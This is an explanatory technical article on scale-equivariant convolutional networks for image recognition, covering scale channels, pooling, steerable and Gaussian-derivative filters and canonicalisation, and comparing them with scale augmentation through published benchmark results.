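$$\int f(x-u)\,\frac{1}{s^2}\,h\!\left(\frac{u}{s}\right)du = \int f\!\left(s\left(\frac{x}{s}-v\right)\right)h(v)\,dv$$

The left side is the enlarged filter applied to the original image at x. The right side is the original filter applied to the same image shrunk by s, at the matching position x/s.

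For example, the 3 × 3 plus-sign filter gives at most 2 on a plus twice its own size, but halving the image's height and width restores the full response of 5. Enlarging the filter to 6 × 6 and dividing its weights by 4 also gives 5, because each of the large plus's 20 pixels contributes ¼.

Jansson and Lindeberg show that the equivalence extends to networks with many layers. Lindeberg (2020) explains in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* that resizing the filters and resizing the images have different strengths in practice. Resizing the filters keeps the outputs for all scales at the same resolution, which makes them easier to combine. But there is no obvious way to enlarge a 3 × 3 filter, or a step that takes the maximum of 2 × 2 values, by a factor such as 1.3. Resizing the images avoids that problem because the network inside each channel stays the same.

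### Scale pooling

Scale pooling turns this equivariance into the invariance a classifier needs. It combines the channels in a way that ignores their order, for example by taking the largest output.

Suppose a network was trained on cars 45 pixels wide. Its score for "car" is 1 at 22.5 pixels, 6 at 45 pixels, 2 at 90 pixels and 0 at 180 pixels or more. The table shows the scores from three channels as the car grows.

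| Width of the car | Half-size copy | Original size | Double-size copy | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 px | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 90 px | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 180 px | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When the car doubles from 45 to 90 pixels, the scores move one column to the left and the largest stays at 6. When the car doubles again to 180 pixels, the matching channel would be a quarter-size copy, which this network doesn't have, so the largest score falls. With an unlimited range of channels, the set of scores would be the same at every size, and any pooling that ignores order would be exactly invariant.

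Averaging also ignores order, but it is more sensitive to the ends of the range. In the table, the average falls from 3 to 2.67 at the first doubling because a 0 replaces a score of 1.

Joining the channels' outputs into one long list and training another layer on it does not give invariance, because that layer has separate weights for each channel. If all the training cars are 45 pixels wide, the training data provide no useful information about how to weight the high score that a 90-pixel car produces in the half-size channel. Jansson and Lindeberg found that a network of this kind generalised to new sizes about as poorly as an ordinary one.

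Pooling can also keep some of the information about size or position. Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, point out that taking the maximum over scales at each position preserves where a pattern is but discards its size. Taking the maximum over positions at each scale does the reverse. In a scene with several objects, pooling over scales must also combine the positions that match across the rescaled copies of the image. For example, a car 100 pixels from the centre of the original is 50 pixels from the centre of the half-size copy.

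### Pooling inside every layer

Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014), in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, pooled over scale in each layer instead of once at the end. Their layer resizes its input x by several factors, applies the same filter W to every copy, and resizes the results back to a common size. It then keeps the largest value at each position:

$$h = \rho\left(\max_i\; T_i^{-1}\big(W * T_i(x) + b\big)\right)$$

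Here T_i is the resizing, b is a learned constant and ρ is the network's usual nonlinear function. A filter that matches a letter V of one size also responds to a V half as large, because the smaller V matches the filter in the double-size copy of the input. The output has the same dimensions as an ordinary layer's, and there are no extra learned weights.

Early pooling lets the next layer combine parts that differ in size. If an image contains a large and a small circle, one circle filter detects both, and the next layer can respond to the pair. In a network that pools only at the end, each circle matches the filter in a different channel, so no layer before the pooling can combine them. But early pooling discards the sizes, so the next layer can't distinguish two equal circles from a large and a small one.

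Resizing the input to many scales takes a lot of computation. Kanazawa and colleagues used six scales, from about 0.63 to 2 times the original width, and together those copies have about ten times as many pixels as the input.

### Stacks of blurred images

Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, kept the scales separate through the network and allowed filters to combine neighbouring ones. Their theory accounts for the fact that shrinking a digital image loses detail and so has no inverse. This rules out modelling the transformations as a group, in which every transformation must have an inverse. They used a semigroup instead, which requires only that transformations combine consistently and that applying any two in sequence gives another member of the set.

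The network first turns the image into a scale-space, a stack of increasingly blurred copies. The blur prevents aliasing at coarser scales, where the filters skip pixels. Worrall and Welling treat the original image as already blurred by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of half a pixel. The copy for shrinking by a factor of 8 needs a total blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Since the variances of successive Gaussian blurs add, the network applies an extra blur with variance 4² − 0.5² = 15.75, or a standard deviation of about 3.97 pixels.

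Call the copy suited to shrinking by 2^k level k, or f_k. A filter ψ computes its output at level k and position z as

$$[\psi \star f]_k(z) = \sum_{\ell \ge 0}\sum_y \psi_\ell(y)\, f_{k+\ell}(2^k y + z)$$

At level 0 the filter covers neighbouring pixels. At level 3 it uses the same weights on pixels 8 apart, a spacing known as dilation. The sum over ℓ lets the filter include blurrier levels as well.

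Halving the input replaces f_k(z) with f_{k+1}(2z), because the blurred version of a shrunken image is the shrunken version of a blurrier one. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\sum_{\ell \ge 0}\sum_y \psi_\ell(y)\, f_{k+1+\ell}(2^{k+1} y + 2z) = [\psi \star f]_{k+1}(2z)$$

The output is therefore the original output from one level up, at half the size. The next layer receives a stack with the same structure, so equivariance holds through any number of layers.

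Other researchers have extended this construction. *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) applies it to the U-Net, a common design for labelling every pixel, and notes that batch normalisation and functions applied to each value separately preserve equivariance. *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (2021) builds the stack with operations other than Gaussian blur. It also notes that these filters cover a large part of the image after a few layers, because the pixels they use are far apart at the coarser levels.

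The main restriction is that the dilation must be a whole number. Worrall and Welling use only factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so an object that grows by 40% falls between two levels.

### Steerable filters and the pixel grid

Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders removed that restriction in 2019 by defining filters as smooth functions instead of grids of weights. Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed patterns,

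$$\kappa_\sigma = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_{\sigma,i}$$

where each pattern ψ is a Gaussian multiplied by polynomials, and σ sets its width. The software computes the patterns once for every required scale. Training changes only the weights w_i, which all scales share, so enlarging a filter means using the same weights with wider patterns. This works for any factor and requires no image resizing.

In continuous theory these filters are exactly equivariant, but computing them on a pixel grid introduces an error. Sosnovik and colleagues measured it by comparing two orders of operations, resizing the network's output and resizing its input:

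$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert S_s\Phi(f) - \Phi(S_s f)\rVert^2}{\lVert S_s\Phi(f)\rVert^2}$$

With random weights, Δ was not much above 6% after 50 layers. It rose when the input was shrunk by more than a factor of 16. It also rose when filters combined several scales, because the highest scale has no neighbour above it.

Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders (2021) prove in *DISCO* that a filter can be rescaled exactly on a pixel grid only by whole-number factors, and that the way to do it is dilation. Suppose shrinking an image by 2 keeps every second pixel. A three-weight filter on the small image then uses the values at pixels 0, 2 and 4 of the original, as does the same filter dilated by 2 on the original. Shrinking by √2 instead requires values at 0, 1.41 and 2.83, and the last two lie between pixels. The software has to interpolate, and it mixes neighbouring pixels in different proportions at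 each position. No single filter on the original image can reproduce all those mixtures.

For the factors in between, DISCO fits the filter that minimizes the error. If the scales are 1, √2, 2, 2√2 and 4, it needs to fit only the filter for √2. Dilating that filter by 2 gives the one for 2√2, and dilating the original gives those for 2 and 4. On resized handwritten digits, DISCO's equivariance error was 0.004, compared with 0.107 to 0.200 for four versions of the earlier smooth filters.

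Among networks that covered the same scales, those with lower error classified the digits more accurately. Worrall and Welling's dilated filters had no measured error but were less accurate than DISCO, perhaps because they cover fewer scales.

*Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers* (2023) presents a network in which every module is designed to keep the total equivariance error from input to output at zero. The network's layers work on the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and can handle inputs of different resolutions.

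### Whole networks as scale channels

Jansson and Lindeberg returned to the simplest construction, with an ordinary network in every channel, and examined what it needs to generalise. The main difficulty is that enlarged copies of the image are bigger than the area the network was designed to cover.

Their solution is a foveated network, named after the fovea, the small central area of the retina that provides sharp vision. Every channel processes a central window with the same number of pixels. If the window is 112 pixels wide, the double-size channel covers the middle 56 pixels of the original image in fine detail, and the half-size channel covers 224 pixels coarsely. A centred object therefore fills the same share of the window when its size changes and a different channel matches it.

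The alternative is to slide the network across each entire copy. This also finds objects away from the centre, but it treats the scales unequally. In an enlarged copy, the network processes many partial views of an object, such as one wheel of a car, while in a shrunken copy it may process only one view of the whole car. A strong but mistaken response to a partial view can then become the maximum. Jansson and Lindeberg found that this design generalised better than an ordinary network but less well than the foveated one.

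They also recommend training the channels together from scratch. The network can then learn to give low scores to objects that are far too large or small, which scale pooling relies on. Pretraining on ordinary photos does not train a network to do this.

### Gaussian derivative networks

Lindeberg's networks use resized filters made from Gaussian derivatives, which measure how brightness changes across a blurred image. First derivatives respond to edges, and second derivatives to lines and spots. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, write a layer as

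$$J_\sigma(f) = C_0 + \sigma\,(C_x L_x + C_y L_y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(C_{xx}L_{xx} + 2C_{xy}L_{xy} + C_{yy}L_{yy})$$

L is the layer's input after a Gaussian blur of width σ, and the subscripts x and y mark its horizontal and vertical derivatives. The network learns only the six numbers C, which all scale channels share. Each channel has its own σ. Lindeberg's first networks of this type had only about 16,000 or 38,000 parameters.

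In March 2026, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, made the design deeper. They added residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Each block contains two filters of the same width σ:

$$M_\sigma(f) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f + w_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 * f)\big)$$

The filters w₁ and w₂ are combinations of Gaussian derivatives as in the layer above, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network has 18 layers, and σ grows by a constant factor from one level to the next, so later layers cover larger parts of the image.

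The proof of equivariance compares an image f with a copy f′ enlarged by a factor S. A point at x in the original lies at x′ = Sx in the copy, so f′(x′) = f(x). Blurring the original with width σ and the copy with width σ′ = Sσ gives two images that match at corresponding points, because the image and the blur have grown by the same factor.

Their derivatives do not match yet. A change in brightness that took 4 pixels in the original takes 8 in a copy twice as large, so the slope is half as steep. In general, enlarging by S divides a first derivative by S and a second derivative by S². The factors of σ in the layer formula cancel this exactly:

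$$\sigma' L'_{x'} = S\sigma\cdot\frac{1}{S}\,L_x = \sigma L_x, \qquad \sigma'^2 L'_{x'x'} = S^2\sigma^2\cdot\frac{1}{S^2}\,L_{xx} = \sigma^2 L_{xx}$$

Since both channels use the same learned weights, their filter outputs are equal at corresponding points. ReLU acts on each value separately and can't disturb the match. The residual connection adds f′(x′) to one side and f(x) to the other, which are also equal. This gives

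$$M_{\sigma'}(f')(x') = M_\sigma(f)(x)$$

The block's output for the large image is therefore an enlarged copy of its output for the small one. The next block receives these outputs as input, so the same relationship holds through the rest of the network as long as every σ grows by S. Pooling over all values of σ then makes the final scores invariant to scale.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof assumes a continuous image without borders and an unlimited, continuous range of channels, but a real network has a few channels at fixed intervals. If neighbouring channels differ by a factor of √2, equivariance can be exact only for enlargements by √2, 2, 2√2 and so on. For other enlargements, it depends on neighbouring channels giving similar outputs. Lindeberg reports that in scale-channel experiments, reducing the interval from a factor of 2 to √2 improved accuracy substantially, but reducing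 it to ⁴√2 made little difference.

A different error occurs at the ends of the scale range, where the best match can move past the last channel, as it did for the 180-pixel car. Perzanowski and Lindeberg therefore add extra channels at both ends. Filters that combine neighbouring scales make the problem worse, because an error at the top level spreads down with each layer. Worrall and Welling limit this by alternating filters that cover two levels with filters that cover one, while Lindeberg keeps each filter within its own channel. Even so, Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that one network can be fully invariant over a hundredfold range of sizes, because a very distant object shares too little detail with a very close one.

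On a pixel grid, Gaussian derivatives are only approximate. Perzanowski and Lindeberg use a version of the Gaussian designed for grids and calculate derivatives from differences between neighbouring pixels. In their earlier comparison of several methods, this method was the best or among the best. It also saves time because all the derivatives can be calculated from the same blurred image.

Near the edge of an image, wide filters cover positions outside it. A Gaussian with σ = 4, for example, extends about 16 pixels on each side of its centre. Perzanowski and Lindeberg fill the missing positions by mirroring the image, but the network may then respond to a mirrored object. They use only the output at the centre for tightly cropped images, but for images with off-centre objects they have to take the maximum over all positions, which makes the result more sensitive to border effects.

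Subsampling interferes with scale equivariance when a network resizes its filters but not its sampling steps. A layer that keeps every second value skips the same number of pixels in every channel, although the pattern being detected may be twice as large in one channel as in another. The Gaussian derivative networks avoid this by keeping full resolution throughout. Scale channels that resize the image can subsample normally, because a pattern has the same size in pixels in whichever channel matches its scale.

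Full resolution and multiple channels both add computation. A variant of the 2026 design reduces this computation by filtering each input map once and then mixing the results, instead of using a separate filter for every pair of input and output maps. A layer with 64 input maps and 64 output maps then needs 64 filters instead of 4,096.

The two papers by Sosnovik and colleagues also report training times, shown here in seconds per pass through the data. The digit images were 56 pixels wide, and the photos, from the STL-10 dataset, were 96 pixels wide.

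| Network | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.8 | 10 |
| Resizing in every layer (Kanazawa and colleagues) | 33.1 | 55 |
| Dilated filters (Worrall and Welling) | 4.8–5.0 | 40 |
| Smooth steerable filters | 5.1–6.8 | 165 |
| DISCO | – | 50 |

The steerable filters add little time in the small digit network but make the larger photo network more than 16 times slower. DISCO is about three times as fast on the photos because many of its filter weights are zero.

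### Objects that change size independently

All these proofs assume that the whole image is resized by one factor. Rahman and colleagues explain why the theory doesn't extend to local scaling. When a car grows, it hides part of the road, and shrinking it again can't restore the hidden pixels. The change has no inverse, so such changes don't form a group.

Worrall and Welling had responded to a missing inverse by switching to a semigroup. Rahman and colleagues instead replace the real change with a similar one that has an inverse. Their monotone scaling stretches some parts of an image and squeezes others, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet with fixed edges. For a single row of pixels f, with positions from 0 to 1, it is

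$$S(f; l)(x) = f\big(l^{-1}(x)\big)$$

where l is a continuous function that always increases and maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Its slope at each point is the local scale factor. These functions form a group, because applying one after another gives a third of the same kind and each has an inverse. For images, l moves points in two dimensions.

Suppose a row is 100 pixels wide, with a car between pixels 40 and 60. A function that moves 40 to 30 and 60 to 70 doubles the car's width to 40 pixels and squeezes the road on each side from 40 pixels to 30. In a real scene, the car would hide those 10 pixels of road on each side instead. Monotone scaling gets the car's size right but distorts the road around it.

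Rahman and colleagues combine this with canonicalisation, which estimates how an input has been transformed and undoes it before the model processes it. If g is the estimate for input f, T_g the corresponding transformation and M the model, the adapted model is

$$\tilde{M}(f) = T_g\, M\big(T_g^{-1} f\big)$$

The outer T_g restores the original sizes. This step is necessary when the output is a map of object outlines, but a classifier omits it because a class label has no size to restore. The method is exact only if the estimated scale changes in proportion to the object's size. If an object doubles in size, its estimated scale must double too, so that the model receives the same standard form both times.

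One way to find g is to train a function that scores how standard an image looks, then search for the warp with the best score. Running that search for every image is slow. The Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer (DEC) instead uses a small network trained to improve the current estimate of the warp, and applies it repeatedly until the estimate stops changing. In training on batches of ten 224-pixel images, DEC used 5.75 gigabytes of memory and took 0.19 seconds per step, while the search used 43.3 gigabytes and took 0.41 seconds.

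DEC warps the feature maps passed between parts of a pretrained network, not the input image, and brief further training adapts the network to the change. Rahman and colleagues chose to warp feature maps because monotone scaling only approximates real changes in object size. When they canonicalised the input image with a search over 64 possible warps, accuracy on ImageNet fell, which they attribute to distortion of the image.

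DEC's equivariance is approximate even for monotone scaling. The group contains every continuous increasing function, but the software uses only functions made of straight segments that join at fixed, evenly spaced points. If those points are 20 pixels apart, the set includes the warp that doubled the car but not its inverse, which bends at pixels 30 and 70. In tests, DEC made the models' outputs more consistent when objects changed size, but some inconsistency remained.

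## Rescaled training images and equivariant networks compared

Developers can help a classifier recognise cars at unfamiliar distances by training it on resized images or by using a scale-equivariant network, which handles resizing by design. Training on resized images works well for the sizes it includes but helps little beyond them, whereas the best scale-equivariant networks stay accurate at sizes outside their training data. Researchers have shown that advantage mainly on handwritten digits and on small photos resized as a whole. The gain looks much smaller when only the object changes size within an ImageNet photo. In a 2025 test by Rahman and colleagues, approximate scale equivariance improved pretrained networks by less than half a percentage point.

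### Scale augmentation

Scale augmentation means training on copies of images or objects resized by random factors. For whole images, each training step works like this:

1. Take an image and its label.
2. Draw a factor s at random from a chosen range, such as 1 to 4.
3. Resize the image by s, then crop it or pad its edges to fit the network's input.
4. Run the network on the result and adjust the weights to reduce its error.

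The label stays the same, because a resized car is still a car. In detection, the boxes are part of the label and have to grow or shrink with the image. Over many steps, the procedure minimises an average error,

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\;\ell\big(\Phi_w(S_s x),\,y\big)$$

where x is an image, y its label, w the network's weights, p the distribution of factors and ℓ the error on one example. Sizes outside the range don't enter this average, so training does nothing to correct errors on them. The formula also rewards correct answers at each size, not matching responses across sizes. A network can do well by learning one set of filters for small cars and another for large ones, and neither set has to respond to a car that is larger still.

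The distribution p of the scale factor s also matters. If s is uniform between 1 and 4, two thirds of the copies are more than twice the original size. If the logarithm of s is uniform over the same range, half of them are, and each doubling in size has an equal share of the training copies.

A developer can imitate distant cars by shrinking pictures of near ones. Enlarging a picture of a distant car works less well because resizing can't add detail, so the result is blurrier than a close-up from a good camera.

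Most photo classifiers are already trained with some scale augmentation, because the random crops in standard ImageNet training enlarge objects by up to about 3.5 times. To study networks trained without it, researchers need images in which they control the size of every object.

### Digits inside and outside the trained range

Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, built the MNIST Large Scale dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide. It shows each digit at half to eight times its original size, centred in an image 112 pixels wide. The original image exactly fills this frame when enlarged four times, and at the largest sizes part of the digit is cut off.

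They compared an ordinary convolutional network with several kinds of scale-channel network, which run copies of one small network on the image at different scales. The ordinary network had eight convolutional layers and about 90,000 parameters. The scale-channel networks had four convolutional layers and about 70,000 parameters, shared by all channels. They trained each network on 50,000 digits, either all of one size or of random sizes between 1 and 4. The table gives accuracy at five test sizes, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score about 10%.

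| Network | Training sizes | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 61.8% | 99.3% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 14.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 9.9% | 13.6% | 44.9% | 99.4% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 67.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 38.2% |
| Foveated channels, averaged | 2 | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 88.5% |
| Foveated channels, averaged | 1 to 4 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 88.2% |
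| Sliding-window channels | 2 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 93.1% | 41.5% |
| Channels joined in a list | 2 | 9.5% | 46.7% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 13.1% |
| Channels joined in a list | 1 to 4 | 70.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 72.1% |

Within the range of sizes used in training, an ordinary network trained on rescaled images is almost as accurate as the foveated network, whose channels all process a central window of the same number of pixels. When trained only at size 2, the ordinary network scores 53.6% at size 1 and 40.9% at size 4. When trained on sizes from 1 to 4, it scores over 98% at both, within one percentage point of the foveated network.

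Outside the range, the two methods perform differently. At half size, the augmented network scores 67.3% and the foveated network 98.6%, although the foveated network was trained only on digits four times as large. Half-size digits therefore still hold enough detail to be recognised, and most of the accuracy the ordinary network loses at that size is due to poor generalisation. At size 8, the foveated network drops to 88.5%, partly because the frame cuts off parts of the digits.

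Augmentation even reduced accuracy just outside the trained range. On digits shrunk to 0.71 of the original size, the network trained on sizes 1 to 4 scored 93.7%, while the one trained only at size 1 scored 96.1%. On digits enlarged 5.7 times, the multi-size network scored 81.3%, while the one trained only at size 4 scored 93.0%. This is probably because 50,000 images spread over a fourfold range include few examples near either end. A developer who expects cars 20 to 80 metres away should probably also train on some that are nearer and farther.

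The foveated network gained almost nothing from augmentation. Training it on all sizes instead of only size 2 changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points between sizes 1 and 4. Taking the largest channel output instead of the average gave nearly the same results up to size 4, but only 75.9% accuracy at size 8.

The network that concatenates its channels' outputs does poorly after training at one size, even though Jansson and Lindeberg chose the best of many configurations for it. When it is trained with augmentation over sizes 1 to 4, however, it beats the augmented ordinary network at sizes outside that range, with 72.1% accuracy against 38.2% at size 8.

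Wide spacing between channels reduces accuracy at the sizes in between. With channels a factor of 2 apart, the network that takes the largest output scored 97.6% on digits at size 1.41, compared with 99.3% at a spacing of √2. In a separate test, the foveated networks lost the least accuracy as the number of training digits fell, even though the training set covered every test size.

These conditions favour scale channels because every digit sits in the middle of an empty background, so resizing the whole image has the same effect as resizing the digit. Photographs are harder for both remedies.

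### Pasting resized patches into photographs

Augmentation can resize parts of an image as well as the whole. *InAugment* (Arar, Shamir and Bermano, 2021) copies random patches from a training photo, resizes them and pastes them back at random positions, starting with the largest so that it doesn't cover the smaller ones. For ResNet-50, whose input is 224 pixels wide, the method takes three patches and resizes them to 134, 80 and 48 pixels. Each has a 50% chance of being pasted. If a patch contains a dog's head, the resulting image can show the same head at several sizes.

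Arar and colleagues tested robustness to object size by adding a border of 64 to 512 pixels to each ImageNet test photo before the usual resizing and cropping. If the shorter side of a photo is 400 pixels and the border goes on all four sides, a 64-pixel border leaves the objects at 76% of their normal width, and a 512-pixel border leaves them at 28%. The border was a mirrored and heavily blurred continuation of the photo, which avoids a hard edge.

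One copy of ResNet-50 was trained with AutoAugment, a set of colour changes and distortions selected by an automated search, and a second with AutoAugment plus the pasted patches. On images with wide borders, the first copy's accuracy fell sharply, while the second kept a considerably larger share of its accuracy. Adding the patches also raised accuracy on normal photos from 77.6% to 78.2%. The random crops in standard training evidently did not prepare the network enough for objects this small, which makes sense because they mostly enlarge objects.

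However, the pasted patches may have taught the network about more than size. They also clutter the image with misplaced fragments, which gives the network practice at ignoring irrelevant regions such as a photo's border. When the border was black, the copy of the network trained without pasted patches tended to label the photos "television", a mistake due to the border rather than the object's size.

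Arar and colleagues also measured how much resizing alone contributes to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos 32 pixels wide in 100 classes, a network trained with one pasted patch 12 pixels wide scored 76.8% without resizing and 77.7% when the patch was enlarged to 24 pixels. For patches that started at 24 pixels, resizing made no clear difference. They didn't repeat this comparison on the bordered photos, where it would have separated the effects of size and clutter.

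Models trained on rescaled photos can also generalise beyond their training range. Tian and colleagues' ResFormer, trained at up to 224 pixels, lost only 1.5 points at 640 pixels. This seems to contradict the digit experiments, but a photo collection contains both near and distant dogs, so enlarging a photo often produces an apparent size already present in another training photo. The digit training set only went up to four times the original size, so it had no examples at eight times.

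### Nine networks on one benchmark

In 2022, Altstidl and colleagues compared a wider range of architectures on a benchmark called Scaled and Translated Image Recognition (STIR). STIR contains emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects from aerial photos. Each object appears at 48 sizes, from 17 to 64 pixels, and at varying positions in an image 64 pixels wide. The researchers trained networks on one third of the sizes (17–32, 33–48 or 49–64 pixels) and tested them on the other two thirds. For comparison, they also trained and tested networks on all 48 sizes.

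They tested nine small networks, keeping the numbers of parameters similar where possible. The last two, PixelPool and SlicePool, are their own designs. The table gives the time for one pass through the training data.

| Network | How it handles size | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No adaptation | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Spatial transformer | Learns to warp the image before classifying it | 3.2 s | 2.6 s |
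| Ensemble | Runs one network on copies 64, 32 and 16 pixels wide and averages the results | 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Multi-size filters | Applies each filter at five sizes | 3.9 s | 3.2 s |
| Layer-by-layer resizing | Resizes the input of every layer | 3.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Steerable filters | Builds filters from smooth patterns of several widths | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| DISCO | Uses filters fitted to the pixel grid | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
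| PixelPool | Enlarges each filter in steps of 2 pixels and keeps the best response at each position | 94.6 s | 81.0 s |
| SlicePool | Same, but takes all positions from one filter size | 90.7 s | 86.4 s |

No network performed best in every test. After training on the middle sizes, PixelPool was among the best three networks on three of the four kinds of image. The ensemble, SlicePool, DISCO and the other steerable network were each among the best three on two. Based on these counts, Altstidl and colleagues consider scale channels, steerable filters and their own layers about equally effective.

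The results differ slightly when the networks are compared by their accuracy at each size. On the digits, the ensemble, PixelPool and SlicePool were the most stable as sizes moved away from the trained range. The two steerable networks came next, and the rest did about as well as the ordinary network. None of the nine kept its accuracy across large differences in size.

The ensemble succeeds with a simple method. It resizes the image three times, applies the same weights to each copy and averages the results, without special filters. Altstidl and colleagues infer that handling scale once for the whole image may be enough, or even better than handling it in every layer. Their benchmark somewhat favours that conclusion because each image contains one labelled object. A scene with a near car and a distant one would need different scales in different places.

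They also measured how closely each network's internal outputs matched across sizes. Among the four networks they could measure on emojis, those with a closer match were generally more accurate. But there was no apparent relationship between training runs of the same network that differed only in their random starting points. Equivariance alone therefore doesn't determine how well a network generalises.

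The filter sizes SlicePool selects give more direct evidence that the mechanism works. For ten of its 32 outputs, the selected filter size increased with object size, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation was weaker for the other outputs. Boundary effects may partly explain this, because the layers don't pad the image, so each filter size produces an output map of a different size.

Most of the networks lost more accuracy on smaller objects than on larger ones. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that networks learn coarse patterns more easily than fine ones, and a small object consists of fine patterns. Missing detail must also contribute, because an object 17 pixels wide has only 7% as many pixels as one 64 pixels wide. However, the ordinary network on MNIST Large Scale lost more accuracy on larger digits. Trained at size 1, it scored 61.8% on digits half as large and 36.8% on digits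 twice as large. Whether smaller or larger objects are harder to recognize evidently depends on the network and the images.

A thorough search over scale, as in PixelPool and SlicePool, can require a lot of computation. With a base filter 7 pixels wide and a 64-pixel image, the first layer uses 29 versions of every filter, up to 63 pixels wide. On digits, PixelPool took about 78 times as long as the ordinary network. The researchers hadn't optimised the code and expected that using fewer scales would reduce the computation considerably.

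The benchmark is also small, with only 25 training objects per class in the traffic-sign and aerial sets. A different random start can noticeably change the result, so the researchers averaged results over 25 or 50 training runs per network.

### Deeper networks trained at one size

Perzanowski and Lindeberg report more consistent generalisation from their residual networks of March 2026, which build every filter from Gaussian derivatives. They trained the networks only on images at the original size, then tested them at nine sizes from half to double. They used three image collections. Fashion-MNIST shows clothes on a black background, while CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photos of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They filled any empty margins in the resized photos with a mirrored continuation of the image.

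The network had six scale channels spaced by a factor of √2. Five covered the test range, and the sixth added a margin at the fine end.

The network, which has 295,000 parameters, scored 94.3% on Fashion-MNIST at the training size. Its score stayed almost constant across the range of sizes, except for a minor drop at the smallest ones, which Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute to lost detail and the coarseness of the pixel grid. Results hardly varied across five training runs.

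CIFAR-10 is harder because the original photos are only 32 pixels wide and have real backgrounds. A network with 1.78 million parameters scored 92.2% to 92.5% at the training size, about 7 points above the researchers' earlier, shallower Gaussian derivative network. The lead grew to up to 12 points on enlarged photos and 8.5 on shrunken ones. Adding layers therefore improved scale generalisation as well as ordinary accuracy, although each added layer could also have added equivariance error.

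As the CIFAR-10 photos grew, the channel that contributed most to the answer was one with a proportionally coarser scale, as the theory predicts. This pattern was clear when the network took the largest output and more spread out when it averaged all outputs.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg found a third kind of pooling the most reliable overall. It takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the channel scores, which is a smooth version of the maximum. For example, if three channels give a car scores of 1, 6 and 2, the result is 6.02, and it is still 6.02 if the car doubles in size and the scores become 6, 2 and 0.

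Of their datasets, the resized STL-10 set is the most like ordinary photography. The training photos are 96 pixels wide and often include more background than those in CIFAR-10, and the object isn't always centred. The network worked better on these photos when its later layers could use the blurred image as well as the image's derivatives. The researchers report strong scale generalisation on this set too.

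However, the set is cleaner than real photography because it omits about 10% of the original pictures, including most of the blurry, poorly lit, badly off-centre or heavily obscured ones. It has 7,000 training images. Objects in them already vary in size, so "one training size" here means that every image was resized by the same factor, not that every object appears the same size.

For a comparison with other architectures, the researchers also trained a network on the original STL-10 photos, without any resizing.

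| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian derivative, without label smoothing | 2.1 million | 88.05% |
| Wide residual network (ordinary) | 11 million | 88.52% |
| Gaussian derivative, with label smoothing | 2.1 million | 89.36% |
| Harmonic wide residual network | 11 million | 90.45% |
| Steerable filters | 11 million | 91.49% |

The Gaussian derivative network's narrow lead over the ordinary network depends on label smoothing, which reduces overfitting by training a network towards slightly less than full confidence. The two are therefore best regarded as about equally accurate, but the Gaussian network needs only a fifth of the parameters. The version in this table had a single scale channel, so it wasn't scale-invariant. The steerable network beat the ordinary one by 3 points with the same number of parameters, so equivariance can help on ordinary photos when training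 data are scarce, as they are in STL-10.

These experiments show that a network can learn an object at one size and recognise it at others. Perzanowski and Lindeberg argue that a vision system should be able to do this, so that it doesn't have to see a new object from every distance. They also doubt that augmentation works well over very wide ranges. But a developer can easily add resized copies to a training set, which the single-size experiments don't allow. Over a fourfold range like the one in these tests, the augmented digit network came within a point of the scale channels. The single-size tests don't show whether the same would hold for photos.

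### Objects resized within ImageNet photos

Rahman and colleagues used pretrained networks to compare augmentation with adding a module they developed, the Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer (DEC). They resized individual objects instead of whole images. DEC estimates how much to stretch or squeeze each part of a network's feature maps and applies that correction.

For the ImageNet test, software located the labelled object in each photo, cut it out and filled the hole. It then resized the object by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and pasted it back. Training used 10,000 images made this way and testing used 50,000. The table shows accuracy for Swin, a vision transformer.

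| Object resized by | Base | Augmentation | Canonicalised input image | DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 74.66% | 74.71% | 71.37% | 75.31% |
| 0.8 | 76.44% | 76.47% | 73.28% | 77.04% |
| 0.9 | 78.07% | 78.07% | 74.87% | 78.65% |
| 1.0 | 79.55% | 79.56% | 76.04% | 79.86% |
| 1.1 | 79.48% | 79.48% | 76.04% | 79.60% |
| 1.2 | 78.88% | 78.87% | 75.79% | 79.05% |
| 1.3 | 78.53% | 78.57% | 75.32% | 78.73% |
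| Overall | 77.94% | 77.96% | 74.67% | 78.32% |

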